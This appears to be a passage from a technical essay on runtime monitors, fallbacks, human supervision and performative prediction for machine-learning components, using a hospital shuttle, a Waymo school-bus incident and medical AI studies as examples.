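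In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that confidence and other scores based on logits measure whether the component is unsure which of its known answers is right, not whether the input is new. For example, photographs of several objects get low confidence even though the training data contain many of them. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers at the threshold that passes 95% of familiar images. When the monitor used one of these scores, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed on average.

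Feature distances have a related weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with a ROC-AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Larger networks do better, but even with the largest one tested, a classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images could not fully separate them by their features.

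The common remedies also have problems. The networks in an ensemble agree more as their training data grow, even on unfamiliar inputs. Density models can get worse at detecting unfamiliar images as they fit familiar ones better. Training the network to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar images improved detection on most benchmarks, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on noisy or altered versions of familiar images. For the shuttle, the improvement would not be worth it if the detector became less accurate in rain.

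Engineers cannot assume that a monitor will detect what is obvious to them, even if cats and dogs are a hard case and foil blankets an easy one. Confidence scores were no better than chance at separating photographs of striped textures from ordinary pictures, which people would find easy.

### Unusual inputs, wrong outputs and forbidden conditions

A component can handle an unusual input correctly, and neither an unusual input nor an error is enough to show that the system is outside its operational domain. Hodge and colleagues find that some researchers equate "unfamiliar" with "unsafe". They describe a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling may trigger an alarm, although its colour is irrelevant to the task. Similar cases occur on the shuttle's loop.

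| Situation on the loop | Is the image unusual? | Is the detector wrong? | Is the shuttle outside its domain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients cross in foil blankets on a dry day | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| A wall behind a crossing has a new mural | Yes | No | No |
| A van half hides a person at dusk | No | Yes | No |
| Clear ice covers the road | No | No | Yes |
| Walkers now have priority, and people at the kerb step out | No | Yes | No |

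The last row describes a concept shift, which a monitor that checks only inputs cannot detect. To detect it, the operator would have to compare the detector's outputs with what people then did.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge a monitor by how many wrong outputs it rejects. Their experiments showed that very good results at detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety and do not identify the monitor that is best at catching errors. One reason, given in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), is that a classifier usually gets some of its own training examples wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adds that a component may generalise correctly to some unfamiliar inputs.

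A monitor can also examine the component's internal representations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes this for a system that helps aircraft land. The system should discard the network's output if the internal representation lacks the features that the output normally relies on, even if the image looks valid and the network's confidence is high.

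Checking whether the system is within its operational domain is sometimes easier, because engineers can write down the domain's limits and measure some of them without machine learning. A thermometer, for example, would be a better guide to ice than the shuttle's camera. The National Academies give the example of a car restricted to motorways in daytime and good weather. The car could use satellite positioning to check that it is on a motorway, but it would need cameras to check for fog or rain. If a learned component interprets those images, its mistakes can cause the car to misjudge whether it is within its domain.

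### The cost of false alarms

A monitor with good error rates can still produce mostly false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 scenes are unfamiliar, a monitor that catches 95% of them and raises a false alarm in 1% of the rest will produce 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scenes | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar scenes | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
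| All scenes | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms (8.7%) are real. The monitor classifies 99% of familiar scenes correctly, but familiar scenes are 999 times as common as unfamiliar ones, so the 1% it misclassifies produce most of the alarms.

If the shuttle processes a scene about every three seconds, it processes 10,000 in an eight-hour day and raises about 109 alarms. Driving at half speed for ten seconds after each alarm would delay it by about 9 minutes a day. Stopping for 30 seconds would delay it by 55 minutes and also create hazards. If the ambulance entrance takes up 40 metres of the two-kilometre loop and alarms are spread evenly, the shuttle would stop there about twice a day. Each abrupt stop could also make a standing passenger fall.

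These error rates are optimistic. If the monitor accepted 95% of familiar scenes and 60% of unfamiliar ones as familiar, roughly as Li and colleagues found for image classifiers, it would raise 4,995 false alarms and 40 correct ones, and miss 60 unfamiliar scenes. The shuttle would have an alarm about once a minute, and fewer than one in a hundred would be correct.

The better monitor also catches only a minority of the detector's mistakes. Suppose the detector is wrong in 0.2% of familiar scenes and 40% of unfamiliar ones, which makes about 200 mistakes in familiar scenes and 40 in unfamiliar ones. If, within each group, alarms are unrelated to mistakes, the monitor catches 2 of the 200 and 38 of the 40. That is 40 of the 240 mistakes, or 17%, even though the monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar scenes.

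Engineers can adjust the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector will then miss more unfamiliar scenes. Hodge and colleagues recommend a numerical requirement that covers both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. They consider a low miss rate more important for safety than a high ROC-AUC, which summarises performance across all possible thresholds, although the shuttle will use only one. They accept that too many false alarms would make the system slow and lead its operators to distrust it.

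### What nobody can check in advance

In a 2022 paper on when out-of-distribution detection is learnable, Zhen Fang and others proved that an algorithm trained only on familiar data cannot come close to the best possible detector for every kind of unfamiliar input. It can come close only under restrictions, such as limits on what the unfamiliar inputs may be.

Li and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones from a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best monitor that passes 95% of familiar inputs raises an alarm above 1.64 and catches 64% of unfamiliar ones. If the unfamiliar inputs had a mean of −2 instead, that monitor would catch almost none of them. A monitor that raises an alarm above 1.96 or below −1.96 catches 52%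 in either case, which is fewer than the best monitor for that case would catch. The familiar data are the same in both cases, so engineers cannot use them to choose between the monitors.

Real images have millions of values, so an unfamiliar one can differ from the training images in far more ways. The National Academies explain that networks learn to represent only what their training task requires. If training did not require the shuttle's detector to represent how reflective clothing is, a foil blanket may produce much the same features as a coat.

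Testing the monitor is also paradoxical, because once engineers have images of foil blankets, they will want to train the detector on them, and the blankets are then no longer unfamiliar. The National Academies suggest holding back some known novelties to test the monitor. This gives a valid error rate only if the known novelties are representative of future ones, which nobody can check before deployment. A learned monitor of the operational domain has the same limitation, because its test data must represent the conditions outside that domain. Engineers cannot film objects that nobody has thought of, but these conditions are easier to list, and independent teams can collect examples of them, such as footage of fog and heavy snow for the shuttle.

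### When an imperfect monitor reduces risk

None of this makes monitors useless. A monitor that catches half of the dangerous scenes is better than none if responding to its alarms does little harm. Let r be the chance that a response in an unfamiliar scene prevents an injury, and q the chance that a needless response causes one of similar severity. With the numbers in the table, the monitor reduces injuries if

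95r > 999q, or r > 10.5q.

Slowing down gently probably meets this condition because it is unlikely to hurt anyone, but braking at full force while passengers are standing may not. Engineers can therefore accept many false alarms from a monitor that triggers a mild response, but they need a more precise monitor to trigger a drastic one.

The monitor must also work when the detector fails. Suppose that, of the 100 unfamiliar scenes, the weaker monitor misses 60 and the detector misjudges 40. If their errors are unrelated, the monitor catches about 16 of the detector's 40 mistakes. But if the monitor uses the detector's own features, it may pass a scene for the same reason that the detector misjudges it. Its 60 misses could then include all 40 of the detector's mistakes.

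Finally, the other safeguards must stay unchanged. If the hospital uses the monitor to justify running the shuttle in thicker fog or without a supervisor, the total risk can rise.

### Slowing down, stopping and handing over

Slowing down is often the best first response because it leaves other options open. At half speed, the shuttle can stop in 2.5 metres instead of 7.5. It travels half as far while the software waits for five images, and it needs only a quarter of the braking distance. The detector also gets twice as many images of each metre of road. The National Academies recommend that a vehicle slow down and move closer to an object that is hard to identify at a distance, perhaps with brighter headlights. They also recommend leaving a very wide margin around anything new that looks able to move.

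Stopping is often safer still for a train, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop, and the Las Vegas shuttle was hit after it had stopped. The hospital shuttle can usually stop on an empty stretch of the loop, but in the ambulance entrance it should first move slowly out of the way. The shuttle should brake gently if a van is following closely. On ice, hard braking could make it slide.

The right response therefore depends on surroundings that the shuttle may no longer be able to perceive. To creep out of the ambulance entrance, it needs a way to detect people without relying on the component in doubt, such as the supervisor or a separate sensor. Engineers can also mark on the map where the shuttle must not stop.

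Some researchers want to leave this choice to learned models. Hodge and colleagues describe FORTRESS, which uses foundation models (large models trained on very broad data) to generate fallback plans for mobile robots as they move, and AESOP, which uses language models to help choose among fallbacks. These systems could help in situations that engineers haven't planned for, but those situations may also be unlike the foundation model's training data. A fixed list of tested responses is less flexible but easier to assure.

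Handing control to a person takes time. If the supervisor needs four seconds to understand the situation and act, the shuttle travels 20 metres at full speed, so it should slow down as soon as it requests help. Relying on remote staff adds another risk, because many vehicles may send requests at once, as Waymo's did in San Francisco.

The monitor also takes time to run, and the shuttle travels half a metre every tenth of a second. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report how long their methods take to run, and fewer still give the worst-case time, which an engineer needs to calculate a safe stopping distance.

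### A simpler independent channel

The shuttle could also have a second channel that does not depend on the learned detector, such as a laser scanner that makes it brake for any object ahead. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call such a safeguard a guard, and they prefer guards that engineers can build and verify by conventional methods. These can work very well for simple limits, such as using conventional navigation to keep a drone inside a permitted area whatever its learned software does. Designers can also change the job to suit the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is an autonomous shuttle bus on its own isolated track, which would no longer need sophisticated perception.

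A guard adds little protection if it relies on the detector's output. Software that checks whether the planned path is clear of people cannot protect someone the detector has missed. A guard with its own perception can do better, and its task can be simpler. In Tempe, the Uber car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", and never established where she was heading. A guard that treats everything as an object to avoid would not have needed to classify her.

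Simple guards also have limits. Braking cannot address every hazard, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency braking did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. A guard without learned perception may also react late or respond to harmless objects. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car whose main software correctly recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, until the guard detects an obstruction and brakes hard.

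Their solution borrows from nuclear power stations, which have a normal control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds, and a shutdown system as the last resort. In the car, the limitation system would be a separate safety system, which may itself use machine learning and could have changed lanes well before reaching the box. Nobody can assure this middle layer to a high standard, but it reduces how often the car needs the crude backup. This is also a good argument for using an imperfect monitor, as long as engineers base the strong safety claim on the backup.

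The safety gained by adding a second channel is hard to estimate. Suppose the shuttle's detector misses 5% of people in low sun on snow, and the scanner misses 2%. If their failures are independent, both miss the same person in 0.1% of encounters. If the scanner fails only when the detector does, for example when a snowbank hides a child from both, the figure is 2%, twenty times higher. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to confirm full independence by testing, though engineers can gain modest confidence in it and can find signs that it is absent. Until engineers have evidence of independence, they should use a figure nearer 2% in the hospital's risk calculation.

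### Connecting alarms to a model of risk

An alarm means different things in different conditions. On average, 0.1% of the shuttle's scenes are unfamiliar, and 8.7% of alarms are real. Suppose that in low sun on snow 5% of scenes are unfamiliar, and that the monitor's error rates stay the same. The probability that an alarm there is real is then

(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 83%.

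It would be reasonable to slow slightly for an alarm in clear weather, but to walking pace for the same alarm on snow.

A Bayesian network extends this calculation to many factors. It is a diagram in which arrows connect causes to their effects, with a probability for each effect given its causes. Arshadizadeh and colleagues built one for a simulated convoy in which automated vehicles follow a lead vehicle with a human driver. The network combines the speed limit that a learned component reads from road signs, SafeML's check of whether the image is familiar, the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors.

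The network then selects one of six states, each with its own response. If one factor is uncertain, the vehicle continues with caution. If the vehicle is too close to the one ahead, it slows down. If SafeML detects that the sign reader is unreliable, the vehicle falls back to a simpler form of cruise control. In a closely spaced convoy, this is probably safer than braking hard for an unfamiliar sign. Arshadizadeh and colleagues aimed to show that the approach could improve safety, not to measure its real-time performance.

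*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) starts from the hazard analysis. In its example of a self-parking car, a fault tree traces a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, back to conditions that sensors can measure, including fog, rain, light, sun angle and speed. A Bayesian network combines these conditions with uncertainty about the detector and its data. As the car drives, the network estimates how likely the detector is to behave correctly and how uncertain that estimate is. Fog can therefore lower the estimate even when the detector's own confidence is high.

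The result can be no better than the model it relies on. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use simulated drives to learn the limits of the operational domain. Under certain conditions of light and fog, one learned rule puts the car outside its domain above about 44 km/h. Another puts it back inside above about 57 km/h, as long as the rain stays below a certain level. Driving faster is unlikely to make the car safer, so an engineer who reviewed these rules would suspect a gap in the simulated data, whereas the car would have used them as its limits in operation.

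## Checking the people who use and supervise the component

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The car sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Michigan replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. This preliminary account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The agency has not yet determined the cause.

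A test of the car's perception model alone could have shown how often the model is uncertain about a bus's signals. In such a test, this encounter would probably have counted as a success, because the car stopped and asked a person, which is what engineers usually want an uncertain machine to do. The test would not have shown how often agents answer wrongly, or what the car does with a wrong answer. It also would not have covered the wording of the question, which combines two questions, so "no" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

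Waymo says that its software can reject an agent's suggestion, but in Austin the car acted on a wrong one. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither the lack of a licence nor a slow connection seems a likely explanation. The Waymo agents who need no US licence work overseas, and the average one-way delay to agents in the United States is 150 milliseconds, which matters little to a stationary car.

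The hospital shuttle also depends on a human supervisor. Its risk calculation assumes that the supervisor also misses 5% of the people the detector misses, but nobody has measured that figure. Engineers need to measure it in the conditions where the detector fails, because the supervisor may do worse there too.

### Following a wrong suggestion

Automation bias can lead people to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

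| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that the system was simulated, that its 30% error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the readings. The percentages also compare readings made with right suggestions to readings made with wrong ones, so the drop includes any help the right suggestions gave. The experiment shows that radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

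Experience seems to help, though studies disagree about how much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. With only 30 readings in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on the very experienced readers.

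Training may not be enough to prevent automation bias. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, worked through six written cases. Those who received advice with serious errors planted in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether untrained physicians would have done even worse. In another experiment, wrong advice impaired physicians to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. Adding a second person to check the first therefore needs the same kind of test.

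### Overlooking what the machine does not flag

The shuttle's supervisor has a different problem, because the system suggests nothing when it misses a pedestrian. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study of the equivalent problem in breast screening by a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. In the 14 cases where the tool had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the tool and 39% with it.

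The readers looked slightly less closely at these cases when they had the tool. They made 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47, and each fixation was about 4% shorter. These differences seem too small to explain the large fall in sensitivity, so readers may also have seen suspicious areas and dismissed them because the tool had not marked them. The study was small, included far more AI errors than a clinic would see, and always put the reading with AI second.

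The shuttle's hazard analysis suggested a cabin display that shows what the detector has found, so that the supervisor would notice when the detector had missed somebody. But the supervisor might then look at the display more and the road less, or take an empty display to mean an empty road. Engineers should test the display before assuming that it helps.

### Too many alarms

Alarm fatigue is a tendency to respond slowly, or not at all, to alarms after many false ones. The Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program that hundreds of US hospitals used to warn doctors of sepsis, created the conditions for alarm fatigue. An evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays, which Sánchez describes, found that about 88% of the alerts were false and that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases. The evaluation did not measure how doctors reacted to the alerts, so it does not show how many real ones they ignored.

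Even with the better of the two monitors considered for the shuttle, fewer than one alarm in ten is real. If the supervisor must confirm each alarm before the shuttle slows down, and starts ignoring half of them at random, a monitor that detects 95% of unfamiliar scenes leads to a response in only 47.5% of them. An automatic response avoids this loss, but it must be mild enough for the false alarms to be acceptable.

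### Losing skill

People may also lose a skill they no longer practise. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had introduced software to mark possible growths during colonoscopy. They looked only at procedures done without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the software's introduction and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

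The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. He also doubts that somebody with 27 years' experience would lose skill in three months, and suggests the doctors may instead have changed their habits. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, see a reallocation of skill, in which doctors practise less of what the software does reliably and attend more to other parts of the job. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues reply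 that they meant their study to generate hypotheses, which trials should now test.

A prospective trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before that period and 27.2% after it. However, the 95% confidence interval for this group includes a fall to about 23%. In addition, three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

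The Norwegian study also measured doctors who had stopped using the software altogether, while the Polish study measured doctors who were still using it in other procedures. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. The shuttle's supervisor works with the detector every day, which is closer to the Polish doctors' situation. The supervisor must be able to work without the detector whenever it fails or the operator switches it off.

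### Too little time to take over

A supervisor who waits for evidence that the detector has failed may act too late. Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 5 m/s and normally starts to brake 10 metres before a person in its path, but this time it does not. The supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to notice and press the brake. By then the shuttle has covered 7.5 metres and is 2.5 metres from the person, but it needs 5 metres to stop. Braking at 2.5 m/s², it hits the person at √(5² − 2 × 2.5 × 2.5), or about 3.5 m/s (13 km/h).

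To give the supervisor enough time, the shuttle would have to start braking at least 12.5 metres away from anyone it could see that far ahead. If somebody steps out closer than that, even a more attentive supervisor would have to brake without waiting to see what the software does.

### The chance that both fail

Let D mean that the detector misses a person, and S that the supervisor does not brake in time. The probability that both happen is

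P(D and S) = P(D) × P(S | D),

where P(S | D) is the supervisor's failure rate among the people the detector has missed. It equals the supervisor's failure rate over all encounters only if the two failures are independent.

The retrained detector is expected to miss 1.16% of people in winter. If the supervisor fails to catch 5% of those misses, nobody brakes in time in 0.058% of encounters (1.16% × 5%), or about one every nine days. But most of the misses happen in low sun on snow, and the same glare can dazzle the supervisor. If the supervisor fails to catch 40% of the misses, the rate rises to 0.464%, or nearly one a day. Both rates exceed the hospital's limit of 0.01%.

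Testing the detector again would not distinguish these cases, because its miss rate is 1.16% in both, and neither would testing the supervisor on ordinary encounters. In the Nottingham study, readers working alone missed 29% of the cancers that the AI had missed, but with the AI they missed 61%. An assessor who predicted joint misses from the first figure would have expected fewer than half the actual number.

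The supervisor's 40% failure rate may apply only in glare. Glare from low sun on snow contributes 1.00 percentage points of the component's 1.16% miss rate, and clear weather and rain contribute the other 0.16. If the supervisor fails on 40% of the misses in glare and 5% of the others, the combined failure rate is 0.40% + 0.008% = 0.408%, nearly all of it from glare. If the operator suspends the service in glare, the component and supervisor together just meet the hospital's limit, with no margin for error in the estimated failure rates.

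### An accurate model in Thai clinics

An accurate component can fail in practice because of the people, procedures and rooms around it, even when nobody misjudges its output. In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google published an observational study of 11 clinics in Thailand where nurses photographed the eyes of people with diabetes and a Google model checked the photographs for retinal damage. The model had performed about as well as specialists in earlier tests. Many of the clinics could not darken the room properly, which made good photographs harder to take. In the first six months, the system rejected about a fifth of the 1,838 images it received because they fell below a set quality. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

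Refusing a poor image is a sensible fallback, but the patient may then have to travel to see a specialist on another day, even if a nurse could see nothing wrong in the picture. Beede and colleagues relied on observation and interviews, so their study explains how the workflow broke down better than it measures the effect on patients' sight. It also doesn't show that such screening can't work. Sánchez cites a trial of 900 people in which a different retinal system met its accuracy targets at the point of care.

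For the shuttle, the equivalent of a darkened room might be a clean windscreen, a sun visor or a seat from which the supervisor can see the kerb. These are cheap compared with retraining a detector, but engineers who look only at the detector's errors may overlook them.

### When people do better with help

There is also good evidence that AI can help people, some of it from larger and better-designed studies than those showing harm. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, 105,934 women had their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists in the standard way. AI support raised the number of cancers found and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, so there was no sign that it led radiologists to miss more cancers.

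In colonoscopy, the benefit of AI looks smaller in routine use than in an early randomised trial. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers 17,604 routine procedures and reports modestly higher detection with AI, mostly of very small growths, and no gain for advanced adenomas.

| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
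|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women screened (MASAI) | 5.0 | 6.4 | Not tested |
| Colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma, randomised trial | 40.4% | 54.8% | Not possible |
| The same, in routine practice | 27.3% | 29.5% | Not possible |
| Median score of physicians on complex written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |

The first three rows show that people can do better with AI than without it, but they include no result for AI alone, so they do not show that the pair beats either one alone. The last row comes from a trial with 50 physicians, in which GPT-4 alone scored well above the physicians who had access to it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but they did better than either when people alone were more accurate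 than the AI.

Sánchez suggests that help works best when the task is narrow and a person can easily check the output. A radiologist can quickly check a marked spot, but checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This fits the table, although no trial has tested it directly. The user's experience also matters. In the Norwegian trial, the software raised the share of procedures in which inexperienced doctors found a polyp from 31.9% to 39.5%, but made no significant difference for experienced doctors.

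How the system combines the two judgements also matters. On the shuttle, either the software or the supervisor can brake, so the pair cannot miss more people than the detector alone. The pair could still miss more than an attentive driver without a detector, if the supervisor relies on the detector too much. In Austin, a person's answer let a stopped car move again. An answer that lets a vehicle move needs stronger checks than one that stops it. For example, the car could keep waiting if its own cameras still show an extended stop arm.

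### Testing the person and the machine together

The shuttle's engineers can test the detector and supervisor together on a closed stretch of the loop, in real low sun on snow, using dummies as pedestrians. For some dummies, they secretly block the detector's output and record whether the supervisor brakes in time. To show with 95% confidence that the supervisor fails on no more than 5% of such misses, they need 59 trials without a failure, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. A supervisor whose true failure rate is 1% has only a 55% chance of passing, so the engineers may prefer a longer test that allows a few failures.

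Planted errors must also be rare. With the test set's mix of weather, the detector misses somebody about once every three days, so a supervisor who is given a planted miss every ten minutes will be more alert than in normal service. One planted miss per shift would be more realistic. The test would then take 59 shifts, or about six days for each of ten supervisors. The engineers should include the ends of long shifts and supervisors who have worked with the detector for months, because new staff may not yet trust it enough to be misled.

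The scoring should separate errors caused by the machine from errors people would make without it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counts an answer as automation bias only if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. When the shuttle's detector misses a pedestrian, there is no suggestion to match, so the engineers should also run the same trials with the detector off and the supervisor aware that it is off. If supervisors fail on 30% of dummies in glare with the detector off and 40% with it on, glare is the larger problem, but if the figures are 5% and 40%, the larger problem is reliance on the detector.

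Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and holding regular practice with the AI switched off. On the shuttle, this practice has to take place without passengers or pedestrians until the supervisor's unaided performance is known.

A company can test its remote staff by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the live requests, without sending the replies to any car. The Austin question would be a good one to include, both in its original wording and split into two questions. Engineers can also feed wrong answers to a simulated car and count how often it follows them. This would test the companies' claim that the software can reject bad advice, which so far rests mostly on their word.

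The test should also vary the workload. Readers in the Nottingham study took a median of 34 seconds over cases with four or more AI marks, compared with 25 seconds over cases with none. Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), and its recall over school buses covered 3,067 cars. If all of those cars were on the road at once, each agent would have about 44. At 30 seconds a request, an agent who never paused could answer 120 requests an hour, or fewer than three per car. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need help, so nobody outside Waymo can say how close its service comes to that limit. An operator should measure how accuracy changes as requests arrive faster, and set the maximum rate at the point where accuracy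 starts to fall rather than where the queue starts to grow.

### Authority to stop

People who notice a danger also need the power to act on it. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that in November 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while the district's school buses were running, and Waymo refused. The company said that no incident had involved a collision and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimated that Waymo's cars broke the school-bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers did. Such comparisons depend on how many stopped buses each group meets and how many violations are recorded, and Austin's buses carry cameras that many other districts lack.

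Koopman asks whether people outside the company should have a say in such decisions. He also lists measures short of a full halt, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. A district that could halt a service for any reason might use that power too readily. Agreeing in advance on the grounds for a halt, such as a set number of confirmed violations, would limit this risk and make it harder for the company to justify refusing.

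The supervisor should be able to stop the shuttle at any time without permission, using a control within reach. The operations manager must not penalise supervisors for stops that turn out to be unnecessary, or they will hesitate in the doubtful cases the hospital employs them to handle. Supervisors who are dazzled should also be able to suspend the service themselves, because they may notice their poor view of the crossing before any measurement shows it.

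## Checking how the environment responds to the system

As people who cross the hospital loop every day learn that the shuttle stops for them, some may step out closer to it than they did to the old minibus. The shuttle itself would then have caused a distributional shift. A test set filmed before the shuttle starts running cannot include this shift, because the people in the images have not yet encountered the shuttle.

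### Predictions that change what they predict

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set out a theory of such effects. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary learning theory assumes that examples come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution that results when somebody deploys a model with parameters θ. If the loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how wrong the model is about a case Z, the performative risk is its average loss in use:

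PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice in the performative risk because changing the model changes both its outputs and the cases it receives. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the distribution that its own deployment produces, so retraining on the new data returns the same model.

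Suppose the bank predicts a single number, the percentage θ of borrowers who will default, and the percentage who actually default is 10 + 0.5θ. The bank starts by predicting 0, and 10% default. It refits the model to predict 10%, raises its interest rate accordingly, and 15% default. Further refits give 17.5% and 18.75%. Each one halves the remaining distance to 20%, where the prediction and the outcome agree. If borrowers respond more strongly, so that 10 + 1.2θ default, the refitted predictions are 10%, 22%, 36.4% and 53.7%. The seventh would exceed 100%, so the formula must stop holding before then.

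Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most the distribution can move, in Wasserstein distance, for each unit of change in the parameters. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss function curves, and β is an upper limit on how fast its gradient changes. For the bank with squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1. That is why retraining converges when ε is 0.5 but not when it is 1.2. If the condition does not hold, retraining may never settle.

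Retraining can also overshoot. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app forecasts delays there, so that a forecast of θ minutes leads to a delay of 44 − 1.2θ. If the first forecast is 10, retraining gives 32, 5.6 and 37.3, moving further from the stable value of 20 each time. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that combining data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge in a wider class of problems. If the app averages its last two rounds of data, the forecasts after 10 and 32 are 18.8, 13.5, 24.6 and 21.1, and approach 20. Averaging would not solve the bank's problem, because its errors reinforce each other instead of reversing.

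### Why a stable model can still do harm

When the bank predicts that 20% of borrowers will default, 20% do, so retraining changes nothing. But half of those defaults happen only because of the prediction. If the bank charged everyone the rate for borrowers with no risk, 10% would default.

The performatively optimal model is no better for these borrowers. Performative risk measures prediction error, and in this example the optimum is also 20%. The optimal model can even be one that makes people more predictable, as a coin-flipping example from Perdomo and colleagues implies. In a lending version of that example, 70% of one group of borrowers and 30% of another would repay if the predictions had no effect. Each prediction moves the group's repayment rate further from 50%, by a tenth of the prediction's distance from 50%. The stable prediction for the first group is 72.2%, which is correct.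 The optimal prediction is 75%, although only 72.5% then repay. Its squared error is slightly lower (0.2000 instead of 0.2006) because it pushes the two groups' repayment rates further apart, which makes each borrower's behaviour easier to predict.

If a model correctly predicts the outcomes it causes, that is only weak evidence in its favour. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can be calibrated to those outcomes, even under a demanding definition of calibration, and still have the highest possible performative risk.

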